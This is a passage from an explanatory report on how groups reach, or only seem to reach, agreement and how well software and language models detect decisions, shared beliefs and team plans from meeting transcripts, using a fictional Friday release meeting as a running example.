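A group can also agree sincerely because its members haven't told each other what they know. Suppose everyone on a team knows two reasons to ship on Friday: a customer is waiting, and an announcement is ready. Chloe alone knows about a serious bug, Dev alone knows that the backup server is down, and Ed alone knows that the support staff are away. Each of these three sees two reasons to ship and one to wait, but together they know three reasons to wait.

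Psychologists use the term "hidden profile" for an experimental task in which a group can find the best option only if members share facts that each holds alone. Stasser and Titus (1985), in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, asked groups of four students to choose among three candidates for student president. One candidate had clearly more good points than the others. When every student read the full descriptions, 83% of the groups chose that candidate. Other groups had the same information between them, but the researchers had divided it so that the best candidate looked weaker to each student. Only 18% of those groups chose the best candidate. Their discussions mostly reinforced the preferences members already had.

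In 2012, Lu, Yuan and McLeod published a meta-analysis that combined the results of 65 hidden-profile studies, covering 3,189 groups. Groups mentioned more of the information that everyone had than of the information that only one member had, by about two standard deviations. Psychologists commonly call 0.8 a large effect. Groups with a hidden profile were also eight times less likely to find the best option than groups whose members all had the full information. Whether people talked face to face or through a computer made no difference to these decisions.

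Spending longer on facts that everyone already knows doesn't seem to help groups much. In *Information pooling* (Winquist and Larson, 1998), groups of three had to work out which of two professors was the nominee for a teaching award. They spent more of their discussion on information that everyone had, but only the amount of unshared information they discussed affected the quality of their decisions. Even groups that share everything can choose wrongly, because people tend to interpret new facts in favour of the option they already prefer. In later experiments, researchers estimated that almost half of such groups would choose wrongly for this reason.

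These numbers don't measure how often real teams go wrong, because the experimenters arranged the facts to mislead. Colleagues may also do better than strangers. In *Group composition and decision making*, Gruenfeld, Mannix and Neale gave groups a case with several suspects. When members held different critical clues, groups that included people who knew each other were more likely to identify the right suspect than groups of strangers. The strangers did best when everyone had the same evidence.

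An assistant that reported a consensus after such a meeting could be correct. The members may have accepted the plan, but they might still drop it as soon as Dev mentions the backup server.

### Doubts that nobody voices

People can keep quiet about their preferences as well as what they know. In 1974, the management scholar Jerry Harvey described a July afternoon in Coleman, Texas, when his father-in-law suggested driving 53 miles to Abilene for dinner. All four family members went, driving through a dust storm without air conditioning to eat a bad meal. Back home, they discovered that none of them had wanted to go. The father-in-law had suggested the trip only because he thought the others might be bored.

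In what Harvey called the Abilene paradox, a group does something its members don't want because each assumes that the others want it. The evidence for it is weak. Harvey relied mainly on stories from his own life and from organisations, and people who complain after a miserable trip may have wanted to go more than they remember. The paradox probably happens, but nobody has a good estimate of how often.

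Pluralistic ignorance is a broader idea with much better evidence. It occurs when most members of a group privately doubt something but each believes the others support it. In 1993, the psychologists Deborah Prentice and Dale Miller reported that Princeton students were less comfortable with campus drinking habits than they believed the average student was. Students can't, on average, be less comfortable than the average student, so many of them must have misjudged the others.

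In a 2005 survey of company directors, James Westphal and Michael Bednar found that directors tended to underestimate how many of their colleagues shared their concerns about the company's strategy. Where this happened, they were less likely to raise those concerns, and the company was more likely to keep the same strategy despite poor results. A survey can't prove that the misjudgement caused the silence, so the evidence that people misread each other is stronger than the evidence that this changes what groups decide.

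Ana and Ben want to ship, so the Friday meeting isn't an Abilene paradox. But Chloe, Dev and Ed could each believe they are the only one with doubts. Chloe's phrase "if that's what everyone wants" would be consistent with that belief.

People also have social reasons to stay quiet. Concannon, Healey and Purver report in *Shifting Opinions* that people rarely disagree openly in natural conversation, and that inserting disagreement into people's dialogues in an experiment disrupted the conversation. People may hold back even more in a team channel. When other researchers randomly assigned people to discuss an issue by live chat or in person, those using chat disagreed less often, less boldly and for less time.

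### Leaving with different versions

Even when everyone speaks up and the group reaches a decision, its members may remember that decision differently. Joseph Kim and Julie Shah studied this in *Improving Team's Consistency of Understanding in Meetings* (2016), using recordings from the same collection of design meetings as Kim and Rudin. Their model predicted from patterns in the dialogue whether members understood the group's decisions consistently, and it was right 64.2% of the time. The conversation therefore contained some signs of a mismatch, but not enough to identify one reliably.

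Kim and Shah then tested whether a review would help. Thirty people worked in teams to plan a response to an imaginary emergency, with a system that suggested which topics to review. Measures of the teams' understanding were 17.5% higher with these suggestions than with a simpler system. The experiment was small, but it suggests that some misunderstandings are fairly easy to repair once people know which topics to review.

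The furniture pairs had far less trouble. Each student kept a private floor plan, so Di Eugenio and colleagues could compare what the two partners thought they had agreed. The final plans differed in only one case. But the students were agreeing on specific items, in writing, with one other person. A general statement like "So we're agreed" leaves much more room for people to understand the decision differently. Stevanovic's pastors and cantors wrote down each decision as they made it but rarely reviewed their decisions at the end of the meeting, so they could have missed any differences between their notes.

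### What a transcript can and can't show

An observer with an accurate transcript has good evidence for some parts of a shared intention and almost none for others.

| Question | What the transcript may contain | What it usually lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Did members understand the proposal? | Questions, repetitions, relevant replies | Nods, eye contact, different meanings that nobody noticed |
| Did they accept it? | A yes, a condition, an alternative, a change of subject | Tone of voice, the reason for a silence |
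| Do they prefer it? | Stated preferences and objections | Preferences and doubts they kept private |
| Would they still accept it if they pooled what they know? | The facts that somebody mentioned | Facts that only one member knows |
| Do they have the same version of it? | A recap, if anybody gave one | What each person took away |
| Will they carry it out? | Offers to do particular tasks | What they do after the meeting |

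For the Friday meeting, an assistant could accurately record who supported Friday, who objected, what condition Chloe attached to her "fine", and that nobody responded to Ed's remark. Writing "everyone agreed to Friday" would be inaccurate.

A sound recording might help with Chloe, because her tone could suggest how reluctant she was. It wouldn't help with Dev, who said nothing.

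## Can software detect that a decision was made?

Since about 2007, researchers have been building software to find the decisions in recorded meetings. Finding a decision is easier than inferring what a group intends, because the software only has to point to the part of the meeting where people decided something. That would help a colleague who missed the meeting catch up without listening to all of it. But how well the software does depends a lot on what its developers count as a decision, and most of their definitions don't require every member to agree.

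### Learning from a fictional design team

Much of this work uses the AMI corpus, a public collection of 100 hours of recorded meetings. Two thirds of it, according to Idiap's *AMI Meeting Corpus*, shows groups of four playing a fictional design team. According to the AMI Corpus website, the team works for an electronics company that finds existing television remote controls ugly and hard to use. The team has a day of meetings and individual work to develop a better one. Each person plays the project manager, marketing expert, industrial designer or interface designer.

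Annotators, the people who label such data, divided the transcripts into dialogue acts, which are utterances classified by function, such as suggesting something or asking a question. According to AMI Corpus' *Annotation*, they also summarised each meeting in about 200 words for readers who hadn't been there, with a separate heading for decisions. They then linked roughly a tenth of the dialogue acts to the summary sentences they supported.

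Hsueh and Moore (2007), in *What Decisions Have You Made*, used these links to train a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples how to label new ones. They counted a dialogue act as decision-related if an annotator had linked it to a sentence under the decisions heading. Only 554 of the 37,400 dialogue acts in their 50 meetings qualified. The speakers' words were the most useful clues. People making decisions said "we" more than "I" or "you", and said things like "I don't think" and "I don't know" less often.

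They measured success with an F1 score, which combines precision (the share of flagged items that are correct) and recall (the share of all correct items that the software flags).

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The classifier scored 0.62, or 0.70 allowing for timing errors of up to ten seconds. But it only had to choose from the tenth of the dialogue acts that people had already marked as important. In *Automatic Decision Detection in Meeting Speech*, Hsueh and Moore later described these models as working on parts of the transcripts. Other researchers report an F1 score of only 0.35 for that follow-up.

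Project managers produced 42.5% of the decision-related dialogue acts, although they made up only a quarter of the participants. This may be realistic, since running the meeting was their job. But a classifier given people's roles could learn to treat a manager's remarks as decisions, which would be a problem in a meeting like Ana's. Hsueh and Moore's classifier did about as well without data on roles and meeting types, so developers may be able to leave it out.

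### Looking for agreement

Fernández, Frampton and colleagues (2008), in *Modelling and Detecting Decisions in Multi-party Dialogue*, thought that software would do better if it knew what each remark contributed to a decision. They labelled 17 AMI meetings with three main categories:

- **Issue:** somebody raises the question that the group needs to settle.
- **Resolution:** somebody proposes the option that the group adopts, or restates it afterwards.
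- **Agreement:** somebody explicitly agrees with that option.

In one meeting, the team discusses whether a remote control powered by movement needs a backup. Speaker A raises the issue and then suggests that they "just go for the kinetic energy". B and C say "yeah", B restates the decision as "Okay, fully kinetic energy", and D says "Good".

Their software works in two stages. Separate classifiers first look for each kind of remark, then another classifier checks whether the right kinds occur close together, within about 25 utterances. The second stage can correct the first, so a stray "yeah" need not count as agreement if there is no proposal near it in the conversation.

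The system reached an F1 score of 0.58 in finding the 30-second windows in which people were making decisions. Its recall was 0.88 but its precision was 0.43, so more than half of the windows it flagged were false alarms. The F1 score fell to 0.52 without the agreement category. It was 0.51 with automatic transcripts, but the researchers couldn't rule out that this drop was due to chance. Frampton, Huang and colleagues then adapted the approach to run during a meeting (*Real-time decision detection in multi-party dialogue*, 2009).

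Fernández and colleagues also compared their labels with Hsueh and Moore's for the same 17 meetings. Only 12.22% of the utterances they had labelled were decision-related under the other scheme, and the two sets of labels matched less often than chance would predict. Overlap was lowest for agreement, at about 1.5%, since people writing a summary have little reason to include "yeah". But the two groups of annotators also sometimes disagreed about where a decision was being made at all. An accuracy score for decision detection therefore doesn't mean much unless the reader knows how the study defined decision-related utterances.

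### Counting types of remark

Kim and Rudin tried to detect decisions without using the words spoken. They divided their 95 AMI meetings into windows of about five minutes and counted six types of dialogue act in each: giving information, asking for it, making an offer, directing someone to act, accepting and rejecting. A classifier used those six counts to predict whether annotators had marked a decision in that window. There were three windows without a decision for every window with one.

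Their best classifiers had an AUC (area under the curve) of about 0.87. This means that if one window with a decision and one without were picked at random, the classifier would give the first a higher score about 87% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Software that ranks well can still give poor yes-or-no answers if its cutoff is badly chosen. Two of Kim and Rudin's classifiers had an AUC of 0.87, but their F-measures (F1) were 0.88 and 0.62. An assistant that writes "the team decided X" has to choose a cutoff, so the AUC alone would make it look more reliable than it is. Kim and Rudin also relied on people to label the dialogue acts, while a live assistant would have to label them itself.

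The classifier's weights are the basis for the finding, mentioned earlier, that groups making key decisions exchange a lot of information but rarely accept anything explicitly. Rejections were rare too. Kim and Rudin suggest that once a group has narrowed its options, its members want to check that they have all the relevant facts and that the choice fits their constraints.

This seems to conflict with Fernández and colleagues, whose detector improved when it looked for agreement. The two studies defined decisions differently, which probably explains much of the discrepancy. Every decision that Fernández and colleagues labelled contained an explicit agreement, so looking for agreement was bound to help. Kim and Rudin's labels came from the AMI annotators, who started from a summary and didn't need to find an explicit agreement. Kim and Rudin also used much longer windows, in which questions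 and answers could easily obscure a few acceptances.

### Tracking what a group has accepted

A detector can find a decision without being able to tell which claims the members accept. Common ground tracking tries to keep a running list of them. Khebour, Lai and colleagues (2024), in *Common Ground Tracking in Multimodal Dialogue*, tested it on groups of three who had to work out the weights of five coloured blocks with a balance scale. The tracker keeps open questions, claims with some evidence, and accepted facts in three separate lists. For each relevant remark, it goes through three steps:

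1. **Identify the stance.** A classifier labels the remark as a statement, an acceptance or a doubt, using the words and sometimes also tone of voice, gestures and actions.
2. **Extract the claim.** "Looks like they're fairly equal" becomes *red = blue* if the speaker has just put those two blocks on the scale.
3. **Update the lists.** A statement moves the claim from the open questions to the evidence. An acceptance moves it from the evidence to the facts.

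Logical rules then fill in the consequences. If the group already knows that the red block is lighter than the yellow one, accepting *red = blue* also makes *blue < yellow* a fact.

In the researchers' example, Participant 1 replies "yeah, I suppose" to Participant 3's remark about the red and blue blocks, so the claim becomes a fact. Participant 3 then says that both blocks weigh 10 grams, but Participant 1 answers "wait, let's see", so this claim remains evidence.

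The facts are supposed to be claims that all participants believe, but the tracker adds a claim to the list after one acceptance, even if Participant 2 hasn't responded. This may be reasonable when three people are watching the same scale, since they can all see whether it balances. It is riskier in the Friday meeting, where the tracker could list "we ship on Friday" as a fact once Ben supported Ana, before Chloe, Dev or Ed had reacted.

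The stance classifier had an average F1 score of 0.61, weighted by how common each label was. It had only 195 statements, 61 acceptances and 15 doubts to learn from. People found the task hard too, and their labels for the common ground had a kappa of 0.50, halfway between chance and perfect agreement. A remark like "so okay" could be an acceptance, but the classifier read one such remark as a new statement. Khebour and colleagues warn that these errors could make one participant seem more influential in the group and leave out other people's beliefs.

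To score the lists, the researchers used the Dice coefficient. For the tracker's list *A* and the correct list *B*, it is

Dice = 2 × (number of claims in both lists) / (claims in *A* + claims in *B*)

A score of 1 means the lists are identical, and 0 means they have nothing in common.

VanderHoeven, Bhalla and colleagues (2025) built TRACE, a version that runs while people are talking. TRACE transcribes their speech and uses a camera to follow where they point and look. If someone points at the red block and says "this one's 10", it can replace "this one" with the name of the block. The table compares TRACE's scores on four groups with those of Khebour and colleagues' language-only version, which worked from recordings.

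| Group | Accepted facts, from recordings | Accepted facts, live | Facts and evidence combined, from recordings | Facts and evidence combined, live |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 1.000 | 0.246 |
| 2 | 0.528 | 0.205 | 0.922 | 0.377 |
| 4 | 0.045 | 0.000 | 0.832 | 0.231 |
| 5 | 0.165 | 0.000 | 0.959 | 0.464 |

The scores from recordings are high when facts and evidence are combined, but much lower for accepted facts alone. So the tracker usually had the right claims but couldn't identify which ones the group had accepted. Even the high scores overstate its ability, because this version looked up the claims in human annotations, while TRACE had to extract them itself.

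More accurate transcription wouldn't solve the problem. When VanderHoeven and colleagues gave TRACE human transcripts, its scores for accepted facts were still only between 0 and 0.247. In two of the groups, the live system predicted too many statements and too few acceptances, so it correctly detected claims but never recorded them as accepted facts.

The blocks are also an unusually easy case, because the developers could list every possible claim in advance and all the groups found the correct weights. A team choosing a release date has no measurement that would settle the question, and its members may accept a plan without holding any belief that the tracker could record.

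Another option is to keep a separate list for each person. Markowska, Taghizadeh and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Common Ground*, did this for phone calls between close friends or relatives. Their annotators recorded what each speaker believed and what each took to be shared, with a label for claims that one speaker raised and the other rejected. The annotators agreed fairly well, with an overall kappa of 0.70, but they often couldn't label a remark until they had read the reply. An assistant taking notes live can't read ahead, so it would need to leave some entries open and correct them later. VanderHoeven and colleagues and Khebour and colleagues both suggest tracking individuals as a future improvement.

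### What language models can do now

A developer can ask a language model whether the participants agree, without first training it on thousands of labelled dialogue acts. Heller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in another paper called *Finding Common Ground*, tested six models this way. The best, Llama 3 70B, correctly identified whether a claim supported or opposed a topic 93.4% of the time. On short posts from online debates, no model was right more than 66.7% of the time.

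The researchers then had the models judge whether two simulated participants had agreed in a debate about drug policy. Three of the six models scored at least 9.6 out of 10. This is encouraging but weak evidence. Each score came from only five judgements, and GPT-4, which did the grading, gave itself a perfect 10. Simulated participants also tend to explain their positions in full, and with only two of them, there was no third person whose position the models could overlook.

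Tests on real meetings are rarer. *GADR* (da Silva and Gama, 2026) used Gemini 3.1 Pro to extract technical decisions from five software design meetings, four held by student teams and one by senior researchers. The system first lists possible decisions, then reviews the list for duplicates, omissions and remarks that don't matter to the design. It captured most of the decisions that four senior software architects had identified in the transcripts. When the researchers simply gave the model a transcript and asked for a record, it sometimes merged unrelated decisions or treated passing comments as decisions.

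The more elaborate system introduced a different error. It looks up similar records from other projects to add technical background, and in one case it wrote that an online game should support "500 concurrent connections". Nobody had said this in the meeting; the number came from another project's record. A team member who trusted the notes could spend weeks building to meet that requirement.

For action items, the tasks people take away from a meeting, software must also work out who is responsible. *OSynth* (Porada, Tripathi and colleagues, 2026) measured this on 570 hours of artificial meetings from 160 simulated organisations. It tested one system built on OpenAI's models, including GPT-5.5, and another built on Google's Gemini 3 models.

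| Information available | Correct person, OpenAI system | Correct person, Gemini system |
|---|---|---|
| Audio of one meeting | 48.5% | 6.9% |
| Also its own notes from earlier meetings | 50.4% | 7.1% |
| Also slides, emails and voice samples | 69.0% | 63.0% |

Notes from earlier meetings barely helped, but the slides, emails and voice samples made a large difference. The voice samples probably account for much of it, since a system can't assign a task to Ed if it can't identify his voice. Even the better system got about three in ten wrong. Newer models may do better, but no model can recover a name that isn't in its input.

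The artificial meetings are fairly realistic. People shown a short excerpt from an artificial meeting and another from a real one identified the artificial one 56.3% of the time, only slightly better than guessing. But the software that generated the meetings planned each organisation's decisions before writing any dialogue, so the researchers have an exact answer to check against. Real meetings may not have one, because team members can leave with different ideas of what they decided.

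### What counts as a decision

The AMI Corpus's *Coding Instructions for Decision Discussion Segmentation of the AMI Meeting Corpus* (2007) told annotators to start from the decisions already listed in a meeting's summary and find the parts of the conversation where people made them, so annotators didn't have to judge whether the group had really agreed. The list could include "external" decisions, which came from the fictional company's management. In one meeting, the project manager announces that the remote won't support teletext because the company considers it outdated. Annotators marked such decisions as external, but still counted them.

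One of the examples in the instructions is a lot like the Friday meeting. A team is discussing whether its remote control needs a feature to help people find it. B thinks the design is distinctive enough to be hard to lose. D objects that nobody could see it under the covers or in a couch. A then suggests a device that makes the remote beep, but C thinks this would be technically difficult and perhaps a gimmick. Finally A says, "we've decided not to worry about that for now".

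The summary records that the remote will have no such feature and will be brightly coloured instead. It leaves out "for now", so it presents a postponement as a final decision. It also leaves out D, who raised a sensible objection and never said the answer was good enough. D may have been persuaded, since the group did discuss the problem. But software trained on this example would learn only that a decision was made, not whether D accepted it.

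The other projects use different labels, and most have a similar gap.

| Source | What the label marks | Does every member have to agree? |
|---|---|---|
| Hsueh and Moore | A remark that supports a decision in the summary | No |
| Fernández and colleagues | An issue, its resolution and explicit agreement | No, one person's agreement can be enough |
| Khebour and colleagues | A claim that one person states and another accepts | No, although the list is meant to hold shared beliefs |
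| Markowska and colleagues | What each of two speakers believes and takes to be shared | Yes, for a claim to count as mutually believed |
| da Silva and Gama | A decision that expert readers found in the transcript | No |
| Porada and colleagues | A decision planned before the dialogue was written | No |

In 2008, Fernández and colleagues suggested adding a label for disagreement, but current assistants can still lack a place to record it. *Aleena* (2026) describes an assistant for research software teams in which a language model is instructed to return "decisions" as a list of text strings. It also returns lists of action items, risks and open questions, but the output has no field for who supported a decision, who objected or who said nothing. The model could mention an objection in the text of a decision or under open questions, but it isn't instructed to.

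For the Friday meeting, software of this kind could easily return "Ship the new version on Friday", because the discussion included an issue, a proposal, support from Ben, something close to a yes from Chloe and a closing statement from Ana. An annotator working from a summary might well label it as a decision too, and the software's output would then be scored as correct. The entry could also be right if Ana has the final say. But the entry would be the same if all five had wanted to ship on Friday.

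## Can an assistant work out the group's goal or plan from the conversation?

Another approach is to assume that the team has an unwritten plan or goal and infer which one would best explain what people said, rather than look for the moment of decision. An assistant could then attach a probability to the intent it infers. This works fairly well in experiments where the team does have one plan, but most of the models used can't represent a team that hasn't settled on anything.

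### Reasoning backwards from talk to plan

The method is Bayesian inference, a standard way of revising probabilities when new evidence comes in:

P(plan | talk) ∝ P(plan) × P(talk | plan)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". P(plan), the prior, is how probable the plan was before anyone spoke. P(talk | plan), the likelihood, is how probable this conversation would be if the team had that plan. The assistant multiplies the two for each candidate plan, then scales the results so they add up to 1.

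Suppose an assistant thought before the Friday meeting that F, R and D were equally probable. Suppose also that a team settled on F would be four times as likely to have this conversation as a team settled on R or D. The plans then have weights of 4, 1 and 1, so the probability of F is 4/6, or about 67%. The arithmetic is easy, but the assistant needs a good list of candidate plans and a realistic model of how people talk about them.

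### Plans for a rescue

In *Inferring Robot Task Plans from Human Team Meetings*, Kim, Chacha and Shah (2013) built such a model for emergency teams, so that nobody would have to translate a team's plan into instructions for its robots. In their fictional scenario, radioactive material has leaked in a building where each room contains a patient or a broken valve. The team has two robots, two medical crews and a mechanic, and a robot must inspect each room before people enter it. The scenario allows more than a trillion plans.

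A plan here is a series of steps, and each step is a set of actions that happen at the same time. The researchers first converted every chat message by hand into the actions it mentioned and the order it gave them. The model then describes how a team with a particular plan would produce those messages:

1. The team has a plan, which is probably valid, meaning that it achieves the goals without breaking any constraints. A valid plan has a prior weight of e^α and an invalid one has a weight of 1. The researchers set α to 10, so any valid plan starts out about 22,000 times as probable as any invalid one.
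2. For each action in a message, the speaker picks a step of the plan. Steps with more actions come up more often. If a plan has steps of two, one and three actions, their probabilities are 2/6, 1/6 and 3/6.
3. With probability *w*, which was 0.8, the speaker mentions an action from that step. Otherwise the speaker mentions a random action from all those that came up in the conversation. This noise term allows for mistakes and for ideas that the team later drops.
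4. The speaker usually puts the actions in the right order. A correct order has a weight of e^β and an incorrect one has a weight of 1. With β set to 5, the correct order has about 148 times the weight.

The second and third steps determine how much a single mention counts. If the plan has *N* actions and people mentioned *M* different actions altogether, the probability that a given mention refers to a particular action is

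- w/N + (1 − w)/M if the action is in the plan
- (1 − w)/M if it isn't

For a plan of 12 actions and a conversation that covers 20, these are about 0.077 and 0.010. So one mention of an action makes a plan that includes it about 7.7 times as probable as an equally long plan that doesn't, leaving aside validity and order. Three mentions make it about 450 times as probable, even if the same person made all three.

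Checking a trillion plans for every conversation would be impractical, so the program samples them. It alternates between guessing which steps the messages refer to and revising the plan to fit those guesses, a method called Gibbs sampling. To revise the plan, it proposes a small change, such as moving an action to another step or removing it, and accepts the change with probability

min(1, P(new plan) / P(old plan))

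The program uses the Metropolis-Hastings rule to compare the probabilities of the proposed plan and the current one, given the messages and the current guesses. It always accepts a more probable plan and occasionally accepts a less probable one, which lets it explore. The rule needs only the ratio of the two probabilities, so the program doesn't have to add up the probabilities of all possible plans. Standard planning software checks whether each proposed plan is valid. For each conversation, the program ran 3,000 rounds of 400 proposed changes each.

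Kim and colleagues tested the model on 23 teams of two, who planned the rescue by text chat. Afterwards, each person wrote down the final plan, and an analyst resolved any differences. On average, 19% of the actions people mentioned weren't in the final plan.

| Planning information given to the model | Inferred actions that were in the plan | Unused actions correctly left out | Pairs of actions in the right order | Average |
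|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 92.2% | 71.0% | 85.8% | 83.0% |
| One patient and one robot missing | 91.4% | 67.9% | 84.1% | 81.1% |
| Rule about inspecting rooms first missing | 90.8% | 68.5% | 84.2% | 81.1% |
| None | 88.8% | 68.2% | 73.4% | 76.8% |

The 83.0% accuracy is an average of three measures, not the share of plans the model inferred perfectly. Planning constraints mostly helped the model infer the order of the actions, where its score rose by 12.4 percentage points. They helped much less with inferring which actions the team had chosen.

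The constraints probably wouldn't help with the Friday meeting. Shipping on Friday, shipping a reduced version and delaying are all valid plans, so they have the same prior weight, which doesn't affect how they compare. The constraints would matter only if they ruled out one of the plans, for example because the tests couldn't finish before Monday.

More seriously, the model assumes the team has agreed on a final plan. It also ignores who sent each message, and the coding doesn't record whether a message suggested, accepted or rejected something. If Chloe said "we shouldn't ship on Friday", the model would treat this as another mention of shipping on Friday, and so as evidence that the team plans to do it.

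These shortcuts are more reasonable for two people who share a goal and have little time. Kim and colleagues also tried the system with a real robot and had the two planners confirm the inferred plan before the robot carried it out.

### Later tests of the rescue model

*Inferring Team Task Plans from Human Meetings* (Kim, Chacha and Shah, 2015), a longer version of the work, reported an average accuracy of 86% with 96 participants. The participants' conversations were harder to interpret, since 36% of the actions they mentioned didn't end up in the final plan. But the program started its search only two to five changes away from the correct plan. A real assistant wouldn't know where to start, so the 86% probably overstates how well it would do.

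Joseph Kim, Woicik and colleagues (2018) tested the 2015 model on conversations about four planning tasks in *Learning to Infer Final Plans in Human Team Planning*. The model's F1 scores were between 0.37 and 0.47, and only 2% of the plans it produced were valid. On the two emergency tasks, it did worse than a simple program that built a plan around every action anyone had mentioned.

Their own method uses some of the information that the earlier model ignored. For each action, it considers how often and when people mentioned it, what kind of dialogue act it appeared in, and whether the listener reacted positively, negatively or with partial support. The program selects the actions that the team probably committed to, and planning software adds the missing ones. This second stage matters because in some tasks, about half of the actions in the final plan never came up in the conversation.

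The program learns without being told any team's real plan. Instead, it tries to minimise

cost of the plan + λ × number of mentioned actions left out

where λ sets the penalty for ignoring what people said. This favours efficient plans that include most of the team's suggestions. It worked better than the 2015 model on all four tasks, with F1 scores between 0.47 and 0.72. But the formula makes sense only if the team is trying to combine its suggestions into one good plan. If some members are trying to stop the others, a plan that includes most of what everybody mentioned may be one that nobody wants.

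The number of times people mentioned an action was the most informative feature, even with listeners' reactions available. All the teams had two members, so the study can't show whether counting mentions would also work when a talkative minority makes most of them. Joseph Kim and colleagues left the effects of authority, expertise and group size to future work.

### Treating the team as one agent

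People also reveal their goals through what they do. *Inferring the Goals of Communicating Agents from Actions and Instructions* (Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2023) combines evidence from what people do and what they say in a simple computer game. A human and a robot move through a maze of coloured doors and keys to reach one of four gems. The human knows which gem they are after and can give the robot an instruction, such as asking it to unlock the blue door. An outside observer has to work out which gem the team wants.

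A complete model would be complicated. It would have to represent what the robot believes about the goal, how the human chooses words to inform the robot, how the robot interprets that choice, and so on. Ying and colleagues avoid this by treating the pair as a single agent with one goal, *g*, and one joint plan:

P(g | instruction, actions) ∝ P(g) × P(instruction | plan for g) × P(actions | plan for g)

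All four gems start out equally probable. GPT-3, a language model, estimates how probable the instruction would be under each plan. The formula for the actions assumes the team usually moves efficiently but sometimes makes mistakes.

Ying and colleagues acknowledge that the model is odd, because two agents who already shared a plan would have no reason to give each other instructions. They defend it as an approximation that lets an observer infer a team's goal without tracking each member's thoughts. The model also resembles a theory of how people cooperate, in which each member asks what "we" want and then acts on the answer.

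In the experiment, 120 people watched animations of the game and selected the gems they thought the team might be after. Half of them also saw the instruction. The model's answers correlated closely with theirs, at 0.96 with the instruction and 0.93 without it.

| Probability given to the correct gem | At the start | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| People, with the instruction | 0.51 | 0.94 |
| People, without it | 0.23 | 0.92 |
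| Model, with the instruction | 0.64 | 0.99 |
| Model, without it | 0.25 | 0.98 |

The instruction helped a lot at the beginning, but by the end the actions alone were almost as informative. That is another reason to watch what the Friday team does after the meeting.

The researchers designed every animation around a single goal, so the high correlation doesn't show that real teams have one. If Ana were heading for the green gem and Chloe for the red one, the model couldn't infer that they want different things and would have to treat one person's movements as a series of mistakes.

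Some newer systems use language models more extensively but still infer one person's goal. Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2025), in *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration*, describe a robot that uses a person's actions and stated preferences to work out what they are cooking. In *Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human–Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals* (2026), a language model predicts what a person would do under each possible goal and compares the predictions with what the person did.

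An assistant could easily model each member as having a separate goal. If five people each favour one of three options, there are only 3⁵ = 243 combinations of favourites, which a computer could check almost instantly. Working out what the group intends for each combination is hard because it depends on how the group makes decisions.

Tracking each person's goals from conversation is also difficult. For *Multi-party Goal Tracking with LLMs* (2023), Addlesee, Lemon and colleagues recorded 29 conversations between hospital patients, their companions and a robot. People sometimes stated or answered someone else's goal, which doesn't happen when a person talks to a robot alone. GPT-3.5-turbo, the best of the three systems they compared, tracked the goals correctly in 62.32% of cases. Newer models may do better. *LLMs and their Limited Theory of Mind* (2025) had language models infer each team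 member's beliefs, goals and commitments and look for mismatches between them. It describes the models' abilities as limited but measurable.

### Learning how a group behaves

An assistant could learn the norms a group usually follows instead of inferring a plan for one occasion. *Social Contract AI* (Fränken, Kwok and colleagues, 2023) tested this with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the second player rejects it, neither gets anything.

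The players were copies of GPT-4 told to be, for example, selfish or altruistic when making offers. Selfish players offered nothing and altruistic ones offered everything. The assistant, also GPT-4, didn't see these instructions. It started with a random policy, played alongside the others, and rewrote its policy after each of five rounds to match what it had observed. When all the players followed the same policy, its offers closely matched theirs after one revision.

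The researchers then mixed the players, making 80% selfish and 20% altruistic. The assistant became selfish in about 80% of the 20 runs and altruistic in the rest. Each run produced only one policy, so the assistant always sided entirely with one faction, and in about a fifth of the runs that faction was the minority. The results seem to represent the group fairly only when averaged over many runs. Fränken and colleagues suggest having the assistant learn several policies in the same run. This would represent the disagreement better, but the assistant would still need a way to choose which policy to act on.

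After the assistant learned to be selfish with dollars, it carried little of that over to dividing grams of medicine. Its offers mostly followed the altruistic policy that the researchers had set as its starting point. It also learned more slowly when altruistic players were rude, and didn't fully match their generosity within five rounds. A team member who objects very politely could pose a similar problem, because their tone wouldn't match their position.

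*SCENE* (Jacniacki and Bilski, 2026) put language models into simulated group chats with unstated norms, such as answering bad news with dark jokes instead of sympathy. When a model broke the norm, the other participants showed disapproval. Claude Opus 4.7 backed down or corrected itself after 84.3% of these reactions, compared with 57.6% for Mistral Medium 3.1. Across the six models, direct criticism led to a correction 80.4% of the time, compared with 61.4% for mockery.

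This matters for quiet teams, because real groups often express disapproval less directly. *Reading the Room* (2026) points out that people commonly enforce norms through silence, avoidance or withdrawing cooperation. If Dev goes quiet whenever Ana announces a deadline, an assistant could easily miss what he means.

In Li, Zhang and colleagues' *NormGym* (2026), a model joins a simulated community, such as the customers of a café, and has to discover an arbitrary rule about where to walk or how to queue. Anyone who breaks the rule gets a visible red cross. Claude Opus 5 did best, completing its tasks without breaking the rule in 55.3% of tests. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 44.0% of tests, but in 90.7% when the researchers told it the rule, so its main difficulty was working out the rule.

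The models learned mostly from their own violations, less from others' violations, and hardly at all from watching others follow the rule. In one case, GPT-5.6 Sol held to a mistaken rule about who could stand near whom, even though other agents had broken it 173 times without penalty. It dropped the rule only after it was penalised itself. An assistant that learned this way might find out how a team makes decisions only by acting on something the team hadn't decided.

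The groups in both studies follow a single, stable norm. Jacniacki and Bilski note that real groups have many overlapping norms, some of which conflict or apply only to certain members. An assistant could correctly learn that Ana usually announces the team's decisions and still not know whether the others accept her right to make them.

### Ten statements from two people

Disagreement causes trouble for all of these methods, and a small calculation shows why. Bayes' rule is simplest here in terms of odds:

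odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the evidence would be if the group had settled on Friday than if it hadn't. Suppose Ana and Ben make ten statements in favour of Friday, each with a likelihood ratio of 2. Each statement doubles the odds that the group has settled on Friday, so even odds become 2¹⁰ = 1024 to 1, or a probability of 99.9%.

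This is correct only if each statement is independent evidence. Once Ana has said she wants to ship on Friday, she will probably say it again whether or not the group has settled on Friday. Her second statement therefore has a ratio close to 1 and barely changes the odds. If the ten statements contain only two independent signals, one from each person, the odds are 2² = 4 to 1.

| What the ten statements amount to | Odds that the group has settled on F | Probability |
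|---|---|---|
| Ten independent signals | 1024 to 1 | 99.9% |
| Two independent signals, from Ana and Ben | 4 to 1 | 80% |
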